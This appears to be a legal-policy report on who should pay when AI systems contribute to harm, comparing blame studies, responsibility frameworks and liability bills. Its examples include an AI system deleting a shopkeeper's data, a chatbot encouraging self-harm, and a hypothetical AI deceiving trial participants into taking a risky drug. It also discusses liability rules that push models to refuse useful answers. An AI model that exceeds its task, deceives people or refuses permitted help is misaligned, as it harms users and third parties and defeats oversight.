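In one of the other three cases, a scammer used a fan's imitation of a woman's voice to fake her kidnapping. In another, a man with kidney disease was hospitalised after a weight-loss plan to which a friend had added advice to fast. In the third, an AI system deleted a shopkeeper's data while fixing a neighbour's website.

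Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Finally, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into payments, and a calculator showed them the effect of their figures. Some saw rules under which payments vary smoothly with fault, while others saw a rule under which payments jump suddenly, such as joint and several liability.

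Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the researchers' checks for both cases, 69 (36%) partly blamed the AI system at least once. They did so more often where the system had plainly contributed. About 40% blamed it for the leaked novel and 37% for the lost data, compared with 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan. People who thought of AI systems as having plans or feelings were hardly more likely to blame them.

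When participants could no longer assign fault to the system, many moved its share to someone other than the company. One had originally assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked novel to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the system. This participant then reduced the company's share to 30% and raised the author's to 25% and the editor's to 45%.

Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage", and how often it occurred depends on how the system's share of the blame should have been redistributed. If the company should have absorbed all of it, blame leaked in 71 of 97 sets of answers (73%). The extra fault went only to the victim in 23 of these, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. If participants could reasonably have increased everyone's share in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 sets (27%). The lower figure is safer to rely on, because the higher one depends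 on the assumption that the company should answer for everything the system did, which is part of what people disagree about.

Most participants did not adjust their findings to get the victim more money. Among those shown a rule with a sudden jump, 10 of 258 sets of answers (3.9%) crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the comparison group. None of the four rules had a clear effect on its own, but the combined results suggested a small shift in victims' favour. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it would have to pay everyone's share, on the assumption, unsupported by the case, that the company had assured the editor his data would be safe.

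The researchers intended the fault for the leaked novel to be split 10% to the author and 45% each to the company and the editor, and participants' average split was roughly the same. That is very different from the 70% in the address case, partly because the editor was only careless. No case included a defendant who meant to hurt anyone. The fake kidnapping involved a criminal, but the police never found him and participants could not give him a share.

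The study therefore provides little evidence of how jurors would divide responsibility between a stalker and an AI company. It also can't show how they would divide it between a developer and a deployer, because one company was both. Participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and worked alone online, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and witnesses and then deliberate together.

Even so, leakage could matter a lot in the address case. Suppose jurors would naturally put 70% of the responsibility on the user, 10% on the developer, 5% on the deployer and 15% on the model. If they moved the model's 15% to the companies, the woman would get $600,000 from the companies under several liability. If they instead divided it among the other three in proportion to their shares, the user's share would rise to about 82%, and she would get about $353,000.

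Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI. Their proposal would protect the woman from this loss however much of the model's share of responsibility was assigned to her attacker, but it would not help a victim who was assigned part of that share herself.

### Three schemes for tracing responsibility

A jury told only to divide 100 points has little guidance. Yao, Hilbert, and Mukherjee and Chang each offer a more structured way to decide what the people behind an AI system are responsible for. Applying each scheme to the address case shows how much of the question it settles.

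#### Yao's types of interaction

Yao classifies the harmful step in an interaction by who planned it. In pure tool use, the user controls each step, as with a search query, and the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply. In joint planning, one side sets the goal or gives advice and the other carries it out. For example, the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) followed ChatGPT's advice when they filed a brief citing cases it had invented. Yao would put more responsibility on the developer if ChatGPT had presented the cases as real ones it had found, and more on the lawyers if it had told them to check. In autonomous drift, the system pursues an aim that nobody gave it, as when a companion chatbot gradually starts encouraging self-harm. Yao then assigns no responsibility to the user and holds the developer strictly liable for the design.

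Joint planning describes the stalker's question better than tool use does. He typed the query and decided what to do with the answer, but the assistant worked out which websites to search and how to combine them. It isn't drift, because the assistant pursued the goal he had set. He remains responsible whether the case is described as tool use or joint planning.

To judge the companies' responsibility, Yao would examine whether the system crossed a high-risk boundary without getting confirmation. Affecting a third party counts as such a boundary, so disclosing the woman's address crossed one. But asking for confirmation would not protect her from a stalker, who would simply confirm that he wants the address. Yao's safeguard protects users from systems that exceed their wishes.

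The scheme's treatment of records is more useful. Yao would require the company that controls the logs to preserve them, and would let a court draw conclusions against it if they were missing. The deployer's logs could show when the engineer turned the filter off, whether anyone received an alert, and how many other addresses the assistant gave out that afternoon.

#### Hilbert's layers of intention

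Hilbert would ask the same three questions about each party: whether a choice is attributable to it, whether that choice caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of responsibility follows. A party is more culpable the more specifically it intended the result. The user intended the attack, so he is the most culpable. The developer is responsible for leaving the model able to disclose addresses if a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the disclosure. The deployer is responsible for offering the service to the public without its filter and for failing to notice that the filter was off.

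One of Hilbert's examples supports giving the deployer more responsibility than the developer. A chatbot fails to connect a message about a school shooting with later searches about a particular school and nearby gun shops, because its designer had removed its memory between messages. Hilbert shifts responsibility away from the developer of the underlying model and towards the chatbot's designer.

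The emphasis on intention is less helpful when a filter is forgotten. Nobody at the deployer chose to run the service without one after the bug was fixed. Hilbert can still hold the deployer liable because his scale of culpability extends down to negligence, but at that end of the scale the company is responsible for being careless, whatever it intended. Grading by intention also gives the largest share of liability to the person least able to pay. Hilbert partly avoids that problem by accepting joint and several liability where several parties' contributions can't be separated, as in a single attack.

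#### Mukherjee and Chang's graph

Mukherjee and Chang treat an AI system's design and records as evidence about the people behind it. They take the goals it was built to pursue as evidence of what those people intended, what it could predict as evidence of what they should have foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of how careful they were. They then draw a graph that connects people, companies and AI systems with arrows, each weighted heavy, moderate or light.

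In the address case, the arrow from the user to the assistant would be heavy because he asked for the address to attack her. The arrow from the deployer would probably be heavy too because, although it had no harmful purpose, it left out an important safeguard against an obvious danger. The developer's arrow might be moderate, but heavier if internal tests had shown that the model often gave out addresses. The assistant appears in the graph only to help trace other people's fault, so no arrow makes it liable.

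If the assistant's records showed that it had flagged a risk of stalking and answered anyway, Mukherjee and Chang would treat this as strong evidence that the companies should have foreseen the attack. That seems fair, but it gives companies a reason to build systems that don't record such warnings. Ramakrishnan similarly expects tort law in general to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A court could reduce this incentive by also treating a lack of sensible risk checks as evidence of carelessness.

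Mukherjee and Chang leave factual causation to the ordinary rules, so the woman would still have to prove that her attacker needed the answer. Their weights also don't set percentages, so a jury given two heavy arrows and one moderate one could reasonably assign 70% to the user, 20% to the deployer and 10% to the developer, or 50%, 35% and 15%. If the user can't pay, several liability would give the woman $600,000 under the first division and $1 million under the second. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full $2 million either way, and the division would matter only to the companies.

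## Proposed liability rules for AI

A jury can divide damages only among the people and companies that the law makes liable, and legislators can change who is liable. Some proposals would make AI developers pay for harm even when they took every reasonable precaution, while others would protect careless developers from lawsuits over the worst disasters. The proposals also differ in how they treat the user's crime. A rule that works well in the address case may work badly in the general-answer case.

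### Who pays for an answer and who gains from it

Ramakrishnan defends ordinary negligence, with some changes, as the main liability rule for AI. He imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to break into databases and then steals from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. If developers were strictly liable for all misuse, this developer would have to pay for the theft just for releasing a model that teaches well. Ramakrishnan thinks almost every court would reject that result.

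Another of his examples is a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to cause harm, it may make the model withhold answers far more often than is good for people. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

The underlying argument is that strict liability makes a developer bear all the costs of an answer, although other people receive most of the benefits. On the earlier figures for the lock question, refusing would cost each innocent user about $1 and prevent an average of 10 cents of harm. Suppose the company earns two cents per answer. Under negligence, it keeps the two cents because answering was reasonable. Under strict liability, if courts correctly identified the burglaries that depended on the answer, the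 company would pay an average of 10 cents in damages per answer and lose eight cents overall. It would do better to refuse, even though everyone else would lose 90 cents per question on balance.

Subscribers usually pay a flat monthly fee, so an AI company that stopped explaining how locks work would lose hardly any revenue. In theory, the company could instead keep explaining them and charge users for the extra risk.

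The choice of rule matters much less for private addresses. Using the earlier figures, refusing prevents $25 of harm per request and costs the user about $5, so a company would refuse under either rule.

### Whether subsidies could solve the problem

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, starts from the opposite concern, that developers take too many risks when other people bear the harm. He accepts that AI also benefits people who don't pay for it, but he thinks governments should reward developers for those benefits directly, with grants, tax credits and prizes, instead of making victims bear their own losses. Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies.

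Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer treats a particular question. In the lock example, a company with a $1 billion grant would still lose eight cents on every explanation, so it would take the money and refuse to answer. Only a payment of more than eight cents per explanation would change its decision. The government would need similar payments for countless other topics, and Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would create such a scheme or that officials could run it well.

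This reply is convincing about individual answers, but a general subsidy could still influence larger decisions, such as whether to release a medical model at all, if it were paid only after release.

### What the negligence defence leaves open

Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse, but he leaves open how far their liability should extend. He thinks judges may need to dismiss many claims early, because mistaken verdicts and legal costs could make companies too cautious even under a negligence standard. It is therefore unclear from his account how easily the woman in the address case could get her claim to a jury.

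Under one proposed reform, if a model clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety, a jury could infer from that alone that its developer was careless. This would probably help a woman who is not a public figure if a model gave her address and routine to a stranger, since that might count as such a violation. Correctly explaining how a lock works would not count, because everyone expects a model to do that.

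Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating risks applies to strict liability as well as negligence. Under either rule, a victim could use a developer's own tests to seek punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. He concludes that liability is not enough, and that the government or independent experts must check whether developers are investigating and reducing risks before anyone is hurt.

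Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's claim that negligence law doesn't treat withholding a model as a reasonable precaution. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If Ramakrishnan is right, a victim could argue that publishing a model's weights was careless in itself, and strict liability would add less than Weil supposes.

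### Weil's case for strict liability

Even under strict liability, a company could argue that the user's crime was a superseding cause. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if it published a model's weights and terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon. He does not think Meta could be liable if publication led a competitor to rush its own model and that model then hurt someone.

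Weil sees an important advantage in strict liability: it gives developers a reason to invent better safeguards, while negligence only requires them to adopt established ones. But Choi argues that although strict liability can force developers to use what they know about preventing harm, it merely penalises them if they don't know how to prevent it at a reasonable cost. He adds that people who think AI is not ready for public release should still prefer strict liability, because they would consider that penalty useful.

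The strength of Choi's objection depends on the kind of information. Developers can already train a model to refuse requests for private addresses. But no safeguard could distinguish the burglar in the general-answer case from an apprentice locksmith who asked the same question. A developer strictly liable for the burglary could therefore avoid paying only by refusing both.

#### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

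Any system of damages becomes weaker when a company can't pay for the harm it might cause. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. Under strict liability, the developer could lose at most its $5 billion in a disaster.

| Safeguards | Cost | Chance of disaster | Safeguards plus the company's expected loss | Safeguards plus all expected harm |
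|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The company would choose the basic safeguards, although the comprehensive ones are much better for everyone else. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the company a better incentive, because stronger safeguards might free it from liability altogether.

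That is only partly true on his own figures. If a court would accept the advanced safeguards as reasonable, the company could spend $50 million on them and owe nothing, which is better than an expected cost of $60 million. But if the court required the comprehensive safeguards, avoiding liability would cost $200 million, and the company would do better to choose the basic ones and risk bankruptcy.

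Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm, the company responsible should also pay for the risk of catastrophe it created. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking a risky drug, and a hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that using the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the victims as punitive damages, $20 million each, so that the company pays for the risk while it still has money.

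He would treat other near misses the same way. If a model helped someone make a weapon capable of killing thousands but the attack injured only three people, those three could receive punitive damages based on the larger danger. The two example cases involve no comparable danger, so this part of his proposal would not increase either award.

Weil recognises that courts ordinarily award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to make them many times larger than the compensation. In his example they are 200 times larger. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, though Weil points out that regulators face the same difficulty with less evidence, because they must decide before anything has gone wrong. He also acknowledges that the method gives companies little incentive to prevent a catastrophe that is likely to come without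 smaller incidents first.

He would therefore also let legislators require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would have to persuade an insurer that its model was safe enough to cover, or persuade investors to put up the money instead. This might work better than the threat of a lawsuit. The AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional argues that managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme losses, whereas they have to pay for insurance before any disaster happens.

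### Strict liability for dangerous capabilities

A narrower proposal would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan contrasts a model that sends email very efficiently with one that can design new pathogens by itself. A criminal could use the email model to spread malicious software, but sending email is not abnormally dangerous. The developer of the pathogen model would be strictly liable for the harm it made possible, while negligence rules would still apply to ordinary crimes such as burglary.

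Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which remains dangerous however careful everyone is. Courts are reluctant to apply strict liability for ultrahazardous activities to manufacturers. The Third Restatement also excludes activities in common usage, so the argument will weaken as more companies build models with dangerous abilities.

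A legislature could remove both obstacles, but it would still have to decide which capabilities strict liability should cover. Ramakrishnan describes a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own, another that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, and a third that finds them only in simple code. He sees no natural boundary between them. Each is more dangerous than the next, but defenders can also use such abilities to find and repair weaknesses. Deciding which models to cover therefore means weighing risks against benefits, as courts already do in negligence cases.

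The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) largely avoids this problem by setting a threshold for the size of the harm. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, has written a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models strictly liable for a catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could sue any frontier developer in the chain for the whole loss.

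The institute gives help with making a biological weapon as an example, so a user's crime would not ordinarily protect the developer. A developer that published its model's weights would remain strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those involving versions that other people had modified. It would therefore be liable even if someone else removed the safeguards, which would give it a strong reason not to publish its most capable models.

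The bill exempts deployers and users from this new liability, though existing claims against them would remain. The bill would not help either victim in the example cases. A threshold based on harm is clearer than one based on capabilities, but it creates an odd difference in liability between an attack that kills 99 people and one that kills 100.

### Product liability and the AI LEAD Act

Product liability focuses on defects, so courts can treat an assistant that reveals private addresses differently from one that explains locks. The Florida judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* treated a chatbot as a product, but Ramakrishnan notes that the question is unsettled elsewhere. Even if other courts agree, product liability applies only when somebody sells or distributes a product. Ramakrishnan concludes that it would not cover a model stolen from its developer, or many models with published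 weights.

Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* that strict product liability could penalise companies for having safeguards. Under the Third Restatement, a product malfunctions when it departs from what its maker intended. A developer that builds a filter to block harmful content intends it to block all such content, so every failure counts as a malfunction, however good the filter is. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". A competitor with no filter would have no such malfunction, so a victim would need to be able to argue that the missing filter was itself a defect.

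In September 2025, Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products under federal law. The Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* presents it mainly as protection for children and other users. But the bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), would let any injured person sue, including someone who never used the system.

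The bill would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise about the product. It would also make a developer strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way. A user's foreseeable misuse would therefore not defeat the claim by itself. But in every case the victim would have to prove proximate cause, so the developer could still argue that the user's crime was a superseding cause.

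A victim who blames the design must normally show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The woman could point to a model trained to refuse requests for private addresses. The man would have a hard time arguing that a model that refused to explain locks was a reasonable alternative, because so many people benefit from the explanation.

The bill makes a deployer liable like a developer only if the deployer substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it. The deployer in the address case forgot to turn a filter back on, which is not intentional misuse and may not be a substantial modification. If it is not, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the federal claim if the developer was a party and could pay. The woman would then have to prove that the model was badly designed, although the clearest mistake was the deployer's. She could probably still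 bring a state negligence claim against the deployer, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

The victim would be better off if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, because the deployer could then owe whatever the developer would have owed. This could help someone harmed through a service built on weights that a foreign company had published.

Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* also defines "deployer" more broadly than usual, to include someone who uses a system for personal purposes. The attacker might therefore be a deployer who intentionally misused the product. That would give the woman another claim against him, but he would still lack the money to pay damages.

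The bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, and as of late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed its status as introduced. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3590* (2026) proposes a similar law and went to a state Senate subcommittee on AI and social media in February.

#### Judging the model as if it were a person

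A Rhode Island bill, S0358, would make an AI developer liable for injuries to non-users if the system's behaviour would count as negligence or intentional wrongdoing in a person, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). The developer could be liable even if it had taken considerable care.

This comparison works well in both example cases. Under *Remsburg*, a human investigator who gave a stranger the woman's address without taking reasonable care could be liable to her, but a locksmith who answered an ordinary question about locks would not be. The comparison also makes the developer pay for dangerous answers without encouraging it to refuse harmless ones. Its main weakness in the address case is that the developer bears the loss even though the deployer disabled the filter.

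#### Newer proposals in Congress

In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Both victims in the example cases are third parties. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the proposal as draft legislation. A separate bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

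Senate negotiators have also discussed a federal duty of care. The commerce secretary could require developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If only the government could enforce this duty, victims could not sue under it. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If the final bill also overrode state negligence law, victims could lose claims they have now.

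### Liability shields and safe harbours

Some proposals protect developers from liability in return for safety measures. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would protect the developer of a frontier model from claims over "critical harms", which kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from criminal behaviour by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

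The proposed liability shield would protect a developer whose model helped a user make a weapon. The developer would lose this protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was only careless. It would also have to publish a safety protocol and a report on its tests, and follow the protocol before releasing the model.

The bill lists topics for the protocol, such as testing and security, but sets no minimum standard for the safeguards. A developer could publish a weak protocol, follow it and keep its liability shield unless a victim proved recklessness. The shield would not apply to either example case, because each has one victim, so a careless developer could owe full compensation to one injured person but nothing to 100 people injured in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's bill has almost the same threshold but would make the developer pay without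 proof of fault.

OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB3444, according to Tolomia (2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 without passing it (Illinois General Assembly, 2026, *SB3444*).

A liability shield that depends on publishing test results gives developers a reason to run tests that the fear of lawsuits might otherwise discourage, which is a better argument for a shield than saving AI companies money. But it also protects developers who report a danger, whether or not they do enough about it.

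California's SB 813, proposed in 2025, instead offered protection to developers that comply with safety standards set by third parties, according to AI Frontiers. Such a *safe harbour* could protect people well if the standards were demanding and somebody checked compliance. A standard for private information might require a developer to train its model to refuse requests for home addresses. If a developer met the standard and its model still gave out the woman's address, she would bear a loss that strict liability would place on the developer.

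Choi discusses a milder approach of judging AI developers by the customs of their profession, as courts judge doctors. A developer would be liable if it departed from every established school of practice, but not merely because a jury preferred a different school. This would give developers room to try different methods while the field is changing, but it would protect bystanders poorly if every school were careless about the same danger.

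*Hyperdimensional* suggests granting developers a safe harbour if they accept a central regulator or follow recognised best practices. It also sketches a system in which AI programs negotiate contracts that allocate risk, and participating AI companies are protected from tort claims. A reader objected that injured bystanders have no contract with the developer. The newsletter had allowed for contracts that compensate third parties, but the woman in the address case would have had no say in the amount.

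California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Neither law gives victims a claim for damages, though a victim could use a developer's failure to follow its published plan as evidence of negligence. Illinois's newer law also requires annual outside audits. Private individuals can't sue under it either, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

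### The European directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The victim must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes that proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the victim shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

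Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's act both caused the injury, the third party's contribution does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. This rule would help the woman once she had established that the defect was a cause of the attack. It is less clear that it would prevent a company from arguing that a deliberate crime broke the chain of causation.

A harder question is whether a true answer can make a product defective. The directive's preamble states that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A company could argue that an address or an explanation of a lock is likewise only information. The woman could reply that the software was defective because it should have withheld her address, but the man could not make a similar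 argument because the software worked as it should in his case.

The directive exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. This could protect some developers who publish their models' weights, but a company that builds a paid service on one of those models could still be liable.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive would have let courts presume, in some cases, a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The woman could have used that presumption to connect the disabled filter to the assistant's answer. She would still have had to prove that the answer led to the attack, which is usually the harder step when someone misuses information.

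### The rules applied to the two cases

*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that different uses of AI and different kinds of harm need different liability rules. The two example cases support that view. The attacker and the burglar owe damages under every rule below, so the table shows which companies might also have to pay. It assumes that the deployer's privacy filter was off in the address case and that the user in the general-answer case revealed nothing about his plans.

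| Rule | Address case | General-answer case | What the rule encourages the developer to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The deployer, and perhaps the developer, if the woman proves carelessness, that the answer made a difference, and that the attack was within the scope of liability | Neither company, because explaining a lock was reasonable | Take reasonable precautions, but perhaps avoid looking for new risks |
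| Strict liability for all harm | Both companies, if she proves that the answer made a difference and the crime does not end their liability | Both companies, on the same proof | Invent better safeguards, but refuse useful answers that earn little |
| Strict liability for catastrophes only | No new claim, so she relies on negligence | No new claim, so he relies on negligence | Make powerful models safer before release, and avoid publishing their weights |
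| AI LEAD Act | The developer, if she proves a defect or carelessness and proximate cause; the deployer mainly if the developer can't pay | Neither company, unless refusing to explain locks would have been a reasonable design | Adopt safer designs that are already practical |
| Rhode Island's comparison with a person | The developer, if she proves that a person who gave the same answer would have been negligent and that it caused her injury | Neither company, because a person who gave the same answer would not have been negligent | Make the model as careful as a careful person |
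| Illinois SB 3444 | The shield does not apply, so she relies on negligence | The shield does not apply, so he relies on negligence | Publish a safety protocol and follow it, even if it is weak |
| A safe harbour like California's SB 813 | Only a company that did not meet the standard, if she also proves an ordinary claim | Neither company | Meet the standard, and perhaps do no more |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The maker of the defective software, if she proves a defect and a causal link or a court presumes them | Neither company, because the software worked as it should | Design software to withhold dangerous information, and keep evidence that it is safe |
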